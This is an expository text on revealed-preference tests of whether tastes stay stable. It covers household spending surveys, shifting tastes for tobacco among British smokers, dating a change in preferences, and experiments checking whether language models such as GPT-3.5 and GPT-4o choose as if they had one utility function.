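Comparing demand equations fitted to different periods is reliable only if the equations have the right form. Suppose a household always spends 12 on tea, so it buys 12 packets when the price is 1, 6 when it is 2, 4 when it is 3 and 3 when it is 4. The price is 1 or 2 in the early years and 3 or 4 in the later ones. An economist who fits a straight line to each period will find that a price rise of 1 reduced purchases by 6 packets in the early years but by only 1 in the later ones. This looks like a change in tastes, but the slopes differ only because the household's demand curve bends and each line fits a different part of it.

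Economists use more flexible equations than this, but Chalfant and Alston point out that the problem remains. Rejecting stable preferences shows only that preferences of one form were unstable, and nobody can try every form. Since their data passed the revealed-preference test, they concluded that earlier studies had found changes in taste because of the equations they used.

That conclusion now seems too strong for the United States. In 1989, Giancarlo Moschini and Karl Meilke estimated a standard system of demand equations for American meat and found a shift in demand. Sakong and Hayes found changes of roughly the same size using different data and without assuming any equations, so a wrong choice of equations is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

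GARP may reject less often because it misses changes that the equations detect, so its lower rate of rejection does not show that it is the more accurate test. Rising incomes are a problem for both approaches, because when total spending explains most of what people buy, the data contain little information about how they respond to prices.

### Choosing how much people spend

Household surveys offer a better solution to the problem of rising incomes. In any one year, surveyed households face much the same prices but spend very different amounts. An economist can therefore estimate what the average household would buy at that year's prices for any level of spending, and run the test at the most revealing levels.

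Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, worked out which spending levels to compare. Suppose households spending 10 in year 1 buy (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). By year 2 the prices are (2, 1), and the typical household spends 25 and buys (10, 5). As before, these two bundles don't conflict. But (2, 4) would cost 8 in year 2, so we look at households that spend 8 that year. If they buy (3, 2), their choice contradicts the year 1 choice, because (3, 2) would have cost only 7 in year 1, when similar households spent 10 on (2, 4).

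Spending of 8 in year 2 gives the best chance of finding a contradiction. If households spent less, they could not have afforded (2, 4), so choosing another bundle would not show that they preferred it to (2, 4). If they spent more, they would buy larger quantities, assuming that people never buy less of a good when they have more to spend, and those quantities are less likely to have been affordable in year 1.

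The procedure continues in the same way, with spending in year 3 just enough to buy the year 2 bundle, (3, 2). Blundell and colleagues call the result a sequential maximum power path. They prove that, for a given order of years and starting bundle, this path produces a violation if any other series of spending levels does. Taking the years in a different order could still reveal violations that this path misses.

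They tried the method on simulated consumers facing actual British prices for 22 goods over 20 years:

- Consumers who chose at random failed in all 10,000 simulations.
- Consumers with stable tastes but small errors in their recorded purchases also failed often. When errors made up just 1% of the variation in budget shares, 87% failed.
- Some consumers moved only part of the way each year from their old purchases to the best ones at the new prices. They failed only if they covered less than 26% of the distance.

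The method is therefore sensitive to noise but can easily miss gradual adjustment. This matters for a history of tastes because they may also change slowly.

Blundell and colleagues used real data on 75,753 British households with two adults, surveyed between 1974 and 1993. They started paths at seven points in the 1974 distribution of spending. Before they allowed for sampling error, the four paths from the median or below had one violation each, the path from the 90th percentile had 11, and the path from the 99th had 28. None of these violations was significant at the 5% level. They found no violations, even before allowing for error, when they used each year's actual mean or median spending, as we would expect if the objection about rising incomes were right.

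On the path that started at median spending, purchases were consistent from 1974 to 1985 and again from 1986 onwards, but the purchases for 1986 contradicted those for 1985. A change of taste in the mid-1980s would produce this pattern. But the violation was significant only at the 10% level, and a search across seven paths and 20 years is likely to find a violation at that level by chance.

Passing the test is also hard to interpret because the test applies to averages across consumers. Few of Becker's shoppers, who choose at random, are individually consistent, but Blundell and colleagues point out that the errors cancel out in a large group. On average, the shoppers spend an equal share of their budget on each good, as a single consumer with a stable utility function might.

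### Different people each year

Averages discard most of the information in a survey, including how widely people differ. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, use the whole distribution of choices. In a random utility model, each person has a utility function, and these functions can differ in any way. Kitamura and Stoye test whether the distribution of utility functions is the same every year. Their test works even if the survey never interviews the same household twice.

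Suppose everyone has 10 to spend on tea and coffee each year. Tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2 in year 1, and the prices swap in year 2. The two budget lines cross where a person buys equal amounts of tea and coffee. Anyone who buys more coffee than tea in year 1 could buy the same bundle in year 2 with money left over. Anyone who buys more tea than coffee in year 2 could have bought the same bundle in year 1 with money left over. A person with one stable utility function can do either of these things but not both.

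Suppose now that 60% of households buy more coffee in year 1 and 50% buy more tea in year 2. The two shares add up to 110%, so if the population is the same, at least 10% of it must have done both. No fixed distribution of utility functions could produce these figures. If the shares add up to 100% or less, some fixed distribution always fits, because we can assume that different people made the two kinds of choice. The whole test for two budgets is therefore

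share choosing the first segment + share choosing the second segment ≤ 1.

With more budgets, checking two years at a time is not enough, for the same reason that WARP can miss longer cycles. The general test has four steps:

1. Cut each year's budget into pieces, so that every bundle in a piece is affordable in the same set of other years.
2. List every way of picking one piece from each budget without creating a cycle. Each list of picks describes one type of consistent chooser.
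3. Look for a mixture of these types that would reproduce the share of households on each piece in each year.
4. If no mixture fits exactly, find the closest one and use repeated resampling to judge whether sampling error could explain the gap.

The example with two budgets has four possible types, three of which are consistent. Kitamura and Stoye's data had up to 336,467 consistent types. *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (2024) instead uses a table of the revealed preferences between pieces, and suggests that this might lead to a measure of how far a population is from consistency, in addition to a pass-or-fail result.

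Kitamura and Stoye used the same British survey as Blundell and colleagues, with data from 1975 to 1999 on households with a car and at least one child. They grouped goods into three to five categories and compared choices at each year's median spending within blocks of seven or eight years. In most blocks, no mixture of consistent types fitted the estimated shares exactly. But the gaps were small and the lowest *p*-value was 0.13, so the test never rejected a stable distribution of tastes.

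The gaps can be explained without any change in tastes. When prices change only slightly from one year to another, the two shares in a comparison can add up to just under 1. Small errors in the estimates then easily push the total above 1. In one comparison from the 1984 to 1991 block, the total was 1.006.

Passing the test is stronger evidence for the model in some blocks of years than in others. In simulations with three budgets and 1,000 people observed on each, the test rejected the model at least 97% of the time for three populations that did not fit it. With 100 people on each budget, the rejection rate ranged from 20% to 93%. Some blocks of real data left very few possible violations to detect. For 1993 to 1999, with three categories of goods, there were only three types of choice behavior consistent with the model, which means that just two of the seven budgets crossed.

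### Stable populations and changing people

Even a powerful test of this kind can't show that individuals have stable tastes. Suppose half the population spends 20% on tea and the other half 80%, like the chooser in the first table before and after the change. In year 1, half buy (2, 4) and the rest buy (8, 1). In year 2, half buy (1, 8) and the rest buy (4, 2). The two shares in the test are 0.5 each and add up to 1, so the population passes, even if everyone switched from one half to the other between the years.

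These figures would be the same if everyone had swapped tastes between the two years. The people who bought (2, 4) in the first year would have bought (4, 2) in the second. Half of the population would individually violate GARP, but a survey that interviewed new households each year would not detect these violations.

Economists can also mistake a change in who is sampled for a change in individuals' tastes. If young coffee drinkers replace old tea drinkers, the distribution of tastes changes even though nobody has changed their mind. Kitamura and Stoye assume that each year's sample comes from the same population, but acknowledge that this is not strictly true of their data because of slow demographic change.

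To say anything about individuals, economists have to link the people in one year's survey to those in the next. In their work on tobacco, Adams and colleagues follow groups of people born in the same years and make this link by assuming that changes in taste never alter anyone's rank in how much they smoke. Someone who smokes more in one year than 60% of otherwise similar people still does so later, even if everyone smokes less. This assumption rules out the swap in the example, and economists can't test it with repeated surveys of different people.

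The alternative is a panel, which interviews the same households repeatedly. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable between single people and couples, using three household panels, including a Dutch one and the Spanish survey that Crawford used to study smokers. It found evidence against stable preferences in all three. However, the hypothesis also requires couples to be collectively rational, which usually means that two partners with different tastes never choose a bundle when they could afford another that both would prefer. A couple who bargain badly could therefore fail the test even if neither partner's tastes have changed.

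## How large a change of taste would explain the choices, and when did it happen?

Omar's tastes reversed completely and he still scored 1, so a CCEI score doesn't measure how far someone's tastes have moved. Adams and colleagues measure this directly. They allow the chooser's taste for one good to change, and calculate the smallest change that would explain the purchases. Aprem and Krishnamurthy adapt the same model to look for the date of a change.

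### A fixed utility function plus a shifter

In Adams and colleagues' model, the utility of a bundle *x* at date *t* is

*v*(*x*) + αₜ*a*,

where *a* is the quantity of one good in the bundle, say tea. The base utility function *v* never changes. The number αₜ is a taste shifter, which adds the same amount to the value of every packet of tea at that date. If it rises from 0 to 2, each packet is worth 2 more units of utility than before. Bundles with equal amounts of tea keep their order, so a new taste for tea can't affect how the chooser would trade coffee for cake.

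A record fits this model exactly when there are numbers *v*ₜ and αₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of dates *s* and *t*

*v*ₛ − *v*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) − αₜ(*a*ₛ − *a*ₜ),

and, for every *t*, αₜ is no larger than λₜ times the price of tea. If every shifter is 0, the first condition gives the ordinary Afriat inequalities. A positive shifter makes it stricter for bundles with more tea. If the chooser passed over such a bundle at a time when tea was especially attractive, its base utility must have been lower than we would otherwise have inferred. The second condition ensures that extra tea never reduces base utility.

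The shifter is in units of utility, but we can convert it into money. A chooser buys tea until the last packet adds λₜ times its price to utility. Part of that comes from the shifter, so the base utility function contributes only

λₜ × (price − αₜ/λₜ).

The expression in brackets is the virtual price, at which someone with unchanged tastes would have bought the same bundle. The virtual price differs from the actual price by αₜ/λₜ, the change in how much the chooser would pay for one more packet. Suppose tea costs 3 and the chooser's willingness to pay falls by 2. The virtual price is then 5, and the chooser buys as if their tastes hadn't changed and the government had taxed tea by 2. Adams and colleagues suggest thinking of health campaigns as taxes of this kind. If tastes change enough, someone might need to be paid to smoke as much as they once did.

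Many sets of shifters can fit the same record. To choose among them, Adams and colleagues use a quadratic programme that minimises the sum of the squared shifters subject to the inequalities. They set the first period's shifter to 0 and fix *v*₁ and λ₁ at arbitrary values, so the other shifters measure changes relative to tastes in period 1. Because the shifters are squared, two shifts of 1 add 2 to the total, while a single shift of 2 adds 4. The programme therefore tends to select several small shifts when either pattern would fit, so a smooth series of estimates is weak evidence that tastes changed gradually.

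### The smallest shift for tea

In the two-period record that fails GARP, the chooser bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase cost 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. Let the taste for tea change in period 2, and set α₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1. The inequalities are

*v*₂ − *v*₁ ≤ −2 and *v*₁ − *v*₂ ≤ 2α₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding them gives α₂ ≥ 1 + λ₂. Because tea costs 2 in period 2, we also need α₂ ≤ 2λ₂. Both can hold only if λ₂ is at least 1, so the smallest possible shifter is 2, with λ₂ = 1. The virtual price of tea then falls from 2 to 2 − 2/1 = 0, which means that someone with the tastes of period 1 would have bought the second bundle if tea had been free.

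This makes the change look enormous, but a much smaller change in willingness to pay would also explain the record. For example, α₂ = 11 and λ₂ = 10 satisfy both conditions and give a virtual price of 2 − 11/10 = 0.9. The chooser would then pay only 1.1 more for a packet of tea than before, instead of 2 more. Any increase above 1 is enough. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a shifter has no clear behavioural meaning, so they report virtual prices. But their programme selects those prices by minimising the shifters, so it may not find the smallest change in willingness to pay.

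The record also doesn't show whether the chooser came to like tea more or coffee less. With λ₂ = 1, a shifter of −2 on coffee fits equally well and raises coffee's virtual price from 1 to 3. A researcher has to choose which good to examine on other grounds, as Adams and colleagues did with tobacco.

### One good can explain everything

Adams and colleagues' main theoretical result, which they call surprising, is that shifts in the taste for a single good can rationalise any record of choices if the quantity of that good is different in every period.

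In the three-period cycle from earlier, the chooser bought 1, 0 and 2 units of the first good. In period 2 she spent 7 on (0, 1, 2) at prices (2, 3, 2), when (2, 0, 1) would have cost 6. If we raise the first good's virtual price in that period from 2 to 3, the rejected bundle costs 8. She could not have afforded it, so there is no cycle. A temporary dislike of the first good in period 2 would therefore explain all three choices. So would a new liking for it in period 3, if that brought its virtual price below 1, because she could not then have afforded (1, 2, 0) in that period. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether her taste for the good fell or rose, or in which period it changed.

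For a record of any length, we can set the good's virtual price so high in every period that, of any two bundles, the one with more of the good costs more. Each bundle is then revealed preferred only to bundles with less of the good. A chain of such comparisons moves towards smaller quantities, so it cannot return to its first bundle, and GARP holds.

The model still restricts choices when a consumer buys the same quantity, in two or more periods, of the good for which tastes may change. The purchases of all other goods in those periods must satisfy GARP by themselves. For example, if a non-smoker's purchases of food and clothes violate GARP, a change in the taste for tobacco can't explain the violation.

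The argument comes from Varian's *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (1988), which considers a good whose quantity is known but whose price is missing. Varian showed that setting the missing prices high enough would "swamp" every other comparison. Virtual prices are also unobserved, so the same proof applies. Varian noted that the extra variable could be a characteristic of the household, such as its size. If tastes may depend on household size in any way, and the size differs at every date, any purchases are consistent with utility maximisation.

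He also proved that any data fit when the price is known and the quantities are missing. *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (Van Bruggen, 2016) gave a counterexample to that proof and supplied a correct proof of the same result.

Varian concluded from these results that researchers almost never observe everything a chooser cares about, so their tests really examine whether the recorded goods can be considered separately from everything else. A shopper with stable tastes could fail a test because of something the record leaves out.

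One remedy is to limit how important the missing good can be. Varian's example uses the same prices as the tea and coffee record. The chooser spends 5 on (1, 2) and then 5 on (2, 1), when the other bundle would have cost 4 each time. She also buys one unit of a third good in the first period and two in the second. The purchases are consistent only if that good cost more than 1 in the first period, so the contradiction remains if we know that she spent less than 1 on it then.

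We can limit changes of taste in the same way. A change in the taste for tea explains the tea and coffee record only if the chooser's willingness to pay for tea rose by more than 1. A researcher with good evidence that it rose by less could reject that explanation. Without such a limit, finding shifters that fit the choices is no evidence that tastes changed, because such shifters nearly always exist.

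A shift in tastes can also be indistinguishable from other kinds of change. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) proves this for a model of risky choices with known probabilities. If adjusting the chooser's utility by a certain amount makes the choices fit expected utility theory, then adjusting either the prices or the chooser's beliefs about the probabilities by the same amount does too.

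### British smokers

Adams and colleagues applied their method to tobacco in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000, when its price rose considerably relative to other goods. They wanted to know how much of the fall in smoking was due to price. The data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households each year. They used data from every second year, partly to give smoking habits time to weaken between observations.

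The researchers followed people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980. Fewer than 5% of smokers start after 25, so few people in this group would have taken up smoking later. They divided the group into people who had left school by the minimum age, then 15, and people who had stayed longer. For each education group, they estimated purchases at three points in the distribution of tobacco's budget share: the 55th percentile (light smokers), the 65th (moderate smokers) and the 75th (heavy smokers). To stop rising incomes from hiding contradictions, they evaluated purchases along a sequential maximum power path.

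The table gives the estimated share of the budget that each group spent on tobacco in 1980 and 2000. The budget covers tobacco and other nondurable goods.

| | Light smokers | Moderate smokers | Heavy smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 6.7% → 3.0% | 8.3% → 6.7% | 10.7% → 9.4% |
| More education | 1.3% → 0% | 3.6% → 0.6% | 7.1% → 2.5% |

Adams and colleagues allowed for sampling error by redrawing the households at random 1,000 times and recalculating the shifters each time. They concluded that the rise in price could not fully explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups, and that tastes must have moved away from tobacco. The evidence is weakest for heavy smokers with less education, whose change in taste was not significantly different from zero in several years.

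Among light and moderate smokers, virtual prices were significantly higher for people with more education. Among heavy smokers, the confidence intervals for the two education groups overlapped. Adams and colleagues infer that education is largely irrelevant to how heavy smokers' tastes changed. That seems too strong, because there may be a difference that the data are too imprecise to establish. Tobacco's budget share fell by almost two thirds among heavy smokers with more education and by about an eighth among those with less.

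The estimates also mix differences between people with changes over time. All six groups share one base utility function, and the shifters measure tastes relative to those of less-educated heavy smokers in 1980. A light smoker's virtual price is above the shop price partly because light smokers never liked tobacco as much as heavy smokers did. A gap between the education groups in 1990 may already have existed in 1980, so we have to look at how each group's virtual price moved to see whether tastes changed.

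The theorem about one good applies here too, because the study has only two goods, tobacco and everything else. Purchases of the one good besides tobacco can't be inconsistent with each other, so some set of changes in the taste for tobacco was certain to explain the data. The study measures how large those changes would have been, assuming that tobacco was the good whose appeal changed. The reasons for that assumption come from outside the purchase data.

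Part of that case is that people learned more about the risks of smoking. According to surveys that Adams and colleagues cite, the share of more-educated people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% in 1984 to 83.3% in 1996. For less-educated people it rose from 39.8% to 72.4%. Their figure for the whole 1984 sample, 25.8%, is lower than the figure for either group, so either the samples differ or there is an error. The pattern fits the larger change in taste among the more educated, but Adams and colleagues leave a formal test to later work. A smoker who always wanted to avoid heart disease, and cuts down after learning that smoking causes it, has changed a belief, but the model still treats this as a fall in the taste for tobacco.

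### What if smokers change places?

Adams and colleagues assume that people keep their rank in the distribution of smoking, an assumption they call "strong but not incredible". They argue that people in this age group had already decided whether to smoke, and that health campaigns seldom target people in a way that would change their ranking.

People who quit are a problem for this argument. Imagine ten people. Five don't smoke, and the others smoke 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 cigarettes a day. The heaviest smoker then quits and nobody else changes. A new survey would show six non-smokers and four people who smoke 5, 10, 15 and 20. If we assume that everyone kept their rank, each of the five smokers appears to have cut down by 5 cigarettes. The lightest smoker would have quit, and the heaviest would have cut down by only a fifth. The finding that heavy smokers' tastes changed least could therefore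 arise even if many heavy smokers quit. Adams and colleagues could not check this because they had no panel data for the period.

Because people often smoke and drink together, Adams and colleagues also checked whether drinking affected the results. They divided each education group into light and heavy drinkers and estimated the changes in taste again for moderate and heavy smokers. People with less education generally still had smaller changes in taste, and the tastes of heavy smokers who drank heavily hardly moved. But in the detailed results, education made a significant difference only among moderate smokers who drank little. These results support a more cautious reading than the paper's conclusion and the 2014 slides, which report a clear difference for every group except heavy smokers who drank heavily.

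### When the date is unknown

In the tobacco study, tastes can change in every period. Aprem and Krishnamurthy assume instead that they change once, at an unknown date τ, and then stay the same. Each good has its own shifter, and α is the list of these shifters. The conditions are

*v*ₛ − *v*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for dates *t* before τ,

*v*ₛ − *v*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) − α · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for dates *t* from τ onwards.

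As before, no shifter may exceed λₜ times the price of its good. The same α applies at every date after the change, so there are far fewer numbers to adjust and more records will fail the test. Aprem and Krishnamurthy also require every shifter to be positive, so the model has to represent someone who turns against coffee as someone who has come to like other goods more.

If the data contain no errors, a date τ is a candidate when these inequalities have a solution. With noisy data, there may be no solution for any date. Aprem and Krishnamurthy then calculate the smallest amount by which they would have to relax the inequalities for each possible τ, and choose the date that requires the least. They do this because at the true date they only have to allow for noise, while at a wrong date they also have to allow for applying the wrong utility function to some of the purchases.

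This sounds as if it should identify the date, but several dates can fit perfectly. The previous section began with a chooser who bought (2, 4), (1, 8), (8, 1) and (4, 2), with prices alternating between (1, 2) and (2, 1). Her taste changed just before the third purchase. If λ₁ is 1 and we let coffee's shifter be negligible, these are the smallest shifters on tea that fit:

| Date of the change | Smallest shifter on tea |
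|---|---|
| Second purchase | 2 |
| Third purchase | 2 |
| Fourth purchase | 3 |

The inequalities hold for all three dates without being relaxed, so the rule of least adjustment doesn't distinguish between them. Choosing the date with the smallest taste shifter rules out the fourth purchase, but the correct date still ties with a wrong one.

More purchases would narrow the range, especially purchases close to the change on budgets that cross. In market data, though, prices in neighbouring periods tend to be similar, which makes a contradiction hard to find. *It's complicated*, the study of singles and couples, reports a *p*-value of 0.138 with Russian data for the consecutive years 2012 to 2014, and attributes the weakness of tests on consecutive years to limited price variation. A researcher who shortens the window to date a change more precisely may therefore be unable to detect it.

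Aprem and Krishnamurthy tested their method on simulated choices between two goods, with quantities *x*₁ and *x*₂. Utility was at first *x*₁ to the power 0.6 times *x*₂ to the power 0.4. From the 26th choice on, each unit of either good added 1 to this utility. The change has no effect when the prices are equal, because the extra utility is the same for every bundle that uses up the budget. When prices differ, it makes the chooser more willing to switch to the cheaper good.

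They compared their method with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard way to detect a change in a series of observations. After each choice, CUSUM divides the choice's probability under the new utility function by its probability under the old one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and signals a change once the total passes a threshold. They therefore had to give CUSUM both utility functions in advance, and only the date of the change was unknown.

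Over 1,000 simulations the two methods performed similarly, although the revealed-preference method used neither utility function. That is impressive because nobody knows a real chooser's utility function beforehand. But the simulated tastes changed once, permanently and by a constant amount per unit, exactly as the method assumes, so we can't tell from this result how it would perform if tastes drifted.

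### Wi-Fi, WiMAX and a news story

Aprem and Krishnamurthy then used real data from a fantasy market that Yahoo and O'Reilly Media launched in 2005. Players traded shares in competing technologies and could see each technology's "buzz", a measure of how many people were searching for it on Yahoo. They studied two wireless technologies, Wi-Fi and WiMAX, from 1 to 29 April, using each day's buzz scores as the prices and the average trading prices of the shares as the quantities chosen.

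The data satisfied GARP from 1 to 17 April but not over the whole period. The inequalities had a solution when utility was allowed to change once, on 18 April. The smallest shifters were 0 for Wi-Fi and 5.9 for WiMAX. Aprem and Krishnamurthy connect the change to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip at about that time.

These data probably don't describe choices from a budget. GARP applies only if traders faced a limit on the sum, across technologies, of buzz multiplied by share price, and Aprem and Krishnamurthy give no reason to think they did. A higher price should also make a good harder to obtain, and it isn't clear why more searches for WiMAX would make its shares harder to obtain. Popularity raises a technology's price in the Buzz data, but it lowers a video's price in Aprem and Krishnamurthy's separate analysis of YouTube, where the price is one divided by the video's number of subscribers.

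This affects how we interpret the change on 18 April. Exciting news about WiMAX would probably increase both searches for it and the price of its shares. In the data, someone would appear to be "buying" more of a good just after its "price" had gone up, the kind of pattern that the method attributes to a change in utility. But traders who wanted only to win the game both before and after the announcement would also have bid up WiMAX shares when they heard the news.

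The match with Intel's announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aprem and Krishnamurthy give no sign that they predicted it. Technology companies make frequent announcements, so one could often be found near any date the method picked. In fact, they credit the WiMAX chip in the main text but a new Wi-Fi product in a figure caption. They also don't report whether other dates satisfied the inequalities. A better test would be to list important announcements in advance and check whether the estimated dates fall closer to them than expected by chance.

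### Tastes that keep changing

Later research has tried to follow utility functions that change continually, which requires more information than one chooser's purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) discusses how to infer a radar's objective from its responses to a drone. The drone's movements serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. Someone studying a shopper usually can't choose the prices, but the radar's observer controls the drone and can choose movements that reduce the chance of mistaking some other behaviour for utility maximisation.

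Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm for a utility function that evolves, which keeps updating its estimate instead of looking for a single date of change. It relies on noisy measurements of the slope of the system's expected reward at the points the system tries while learning. Those measurements are much more informative than a list of choices, but they are available only for some systems. Krishnamurthy also considers radars that deliberately hide their utility function, a possibility that no method in this section allows for.

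Another approach uses data on many people. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) let each person's utility function change in any way from one period to the next. One person's choices can't contradict this model, because utility at each date can be set equal to a bundle's cost at that date's prices, which makes any bundle that uses the whole budget optimal. Choices from a panel of people can contradict it, provided that the distribution of tastes doesn't depend on which budgets people face.

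Suppose an experimenter gives everyone 10 to spend on tea and coffee in each of two periods. For one randomly chosen group, tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2 in the first period, and the prices are swapped in the second. In this group, 20% contradict themselves by buying more coffee than tea in the first period and more tea than coffee in the second. If their tastes had changed, their new tastes would also have stopped them from buying more coffee than tea at the original prices. So in a second group that faces the original prices both times, at least 20% should buy more coffee than tea in the first period but not in the second. If only 5% do, changing tastes can't fully explain the first group's contradictions.

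This lets researchers separate confusion from changing tastes without guessing which good's appeal has changed. Kashaev and colleagues applied the general version of their test to 2,135 people who made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries online. About 8% of them made choices that no fixed utility function could explain. The test did not reject changing utility functions as an explanation for the whole sample, and simulations suggested that it had high power. It did reject a stricter version of that explanation, in which everyone maximises expected utility in each period.

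Researchers can also ask people about their preferences and compare the answers with what they do. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses an Italian panel survey to study whether an earthquake changed how people weigh the present against the future. Because the survey records both stated preferences and spending, the method needs only the direction in which standard theory predicts spending will move when patience changes, not a particular formula for utility or a fixed relationship between what people say and what they choose. It can therefore show whether people became more or less patient, but not by how much. It also works only for households that are free to adjust their spending, because a family that cannot borrow after an earthquake may cut back however impatient it has become.

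## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Experimenters can give a language model as many budgets as a test needs, set prices that make the budget lines cross, and record its answers exactly. This avoids several problems that weaken tests on household data, such as short records, rising incomes and forgotten purchases, but the results are still hard to interpret.

### A hundred points to divide

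In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and to choose whatever it liked most. In each task it had 100 points to divide between two goods, at exchange rates such as 1 point for 2 units. A run consisted of 25 tasks with randomly generated exchange rates, and each run received its own CCEI. The two goods came from one of four domains:

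- risk: money in two accounts, only one of which would pay out;
- time: money today and money in a month;
- social: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger;
- food: meat and tomatoes.

They repeated the run 100 times in each domain, which gave 10,000 choices. They also recruited 347 Americans and randomly assigned them to the original tasks or to one of two variations. The first variation inverted the prices, stating them as points per unit. The second offered a list of 11 options from the budget line instead of letting people divide the points freely.

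| | People, original tasks | GPT-3.5, original tasks | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | GPT-3.5, points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 of 100 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 of 100 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 of 100 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

All figures except the run counts are mean CCEIs. On the original tasks, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in every domain. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

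A hundred runs of one model are more like one person taking a test a hundred times than like a hundred people each taking it once. Each run was scored separately, so a high average score doesn't show that the same utility function fits all the runs. The choices in two runs could each be perfectly consistent on their own but inconsistent when pooled.

### The same taste for money and tomatoes

Chen and colleagues also estimated the utility function that best fit the choices in each domain, using a standard formula with two numbers. One is the weight on the first good, which is 0.5 if both goods count equally. The other measures how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other as prices change.

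People's estimates varied a good deal between domains. For instance, they put a weight of 0.735 on their own payment in the social tasks but only 0.513 on today's payment in the time tasks. GPT-3.5's weights were all between 0.50 and 0.52, and its second estimate was always between 0.46 and 0.52, so it traded off its own money against a stranger's much as it traded off meat against tomatoes.

If both numbers are exactly 0.5, the formula ranks bundles by the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates maximises this sum. If a point buys 2 units of A or 3 units of B, the chooser should put 40 points on A and 60 on B. So GPT-3.5's choices were close to those produced by a simple calculation that doesn't depend on what the goods are.

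By Afriat's theorem, a chooser who follows this rule counts as having a utility function. But GPT-3.5 seems more likely to have applied a rule to the numbers in the prompt than to have happened to have the same taste in all four domains. An experimenter could test this by replacing the tomatoes with something worthless, such as used bus tickets. A chooser who cared about the goods would not buy the tickets, but one who followed the rule still would.

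### Why did the scores fall?

Restating the prices left every budget unchanged, so a chooser with a stable utility function should have bought the same bundles. But GPT-3.5's average score in the social tasks fell to 0.698, and 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.9. In those tasks it also tended to buy relatively more of whichever payment had become relatively more expensive. People's scores also fell in the risk and time tasks under both variations, but by less.

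Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on common patterns in its training text when a task looked unfamiliar. Phrases like "50-50 split" often appear in text about dividing things, so the model may have moved towards the midpoint when the prices were restated. "All or nothing" is common in text about options, so the model may have picked the first or last item on a list. Chen and colleagues call these conjectures speculative and did not test them.

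A habit of splitting the points equally can't explain the low scores by itself. Someone who always puts half their points on each good chooses as if maximizing the product of the two quantities, and so passes GARP perfectly. The habit could lower the score only if the model followed it on some budgets and made incompatible choices on others.

The other conjecture works better. Suppose a chooser with 10 to spend jumps between the two ends of the list, buying only coffee when coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and only tea when the prices are swapped. The chooser gets 5 units each time, and each purchase would have cost only 5 when the chooser bought the other, so the CCEI is 0.5. GPT-3.5 chose the ends of the budget line much more often when it had a list. A list can also cause small violations by itself, because the chooser's favourite bundle may fall between two of the options.

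In a separate study, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models with public weights to divide a sum between themselves and another player, and most chose a nearly even split. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. This is consistent with equal splitting being a habit that the wording of a task can trigger, but Cook and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices and did not test GARP.

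### Larger and smaller models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are large, while the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 versions tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the basic version, each model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. In one variation it received all 25 questions in a single prompt, and in another it chose from 21 listed options. Each cell gives the mean CCEI for the risk tasks, then for the social tasks.

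| | One at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The list of options, which had lowered GPT-3.5's scores, made no significant difference to the two large models but still lowered the scores of the small ones. This suggests that GPT-3.5 struggled with lists because it was less capable, and that larger models have since overcome the problem. Wang and colleagues do not report results for restated prices, the variation that had lowered scores the most in the social tasks.

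Because the models could see their earlier answers, they could keep to a rule by copying what they had done before. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a model can stay consistent within one conversation. Asking each question in a new conversation would be a harder test of whether the model has a stable utility function that doesn't depend on seeing its earlier answers.

### Does an expert role make a model inconsistent?

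*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports very different results from the same kind of test. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini different roles through its standing instructions. The model's mean CCEI was 0.916 with a basic role, 0.298 when it was told to be an economist, and 0.127 when it was told to be a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialists concentrate on the standards of their own field and neglect the overall trade-off.

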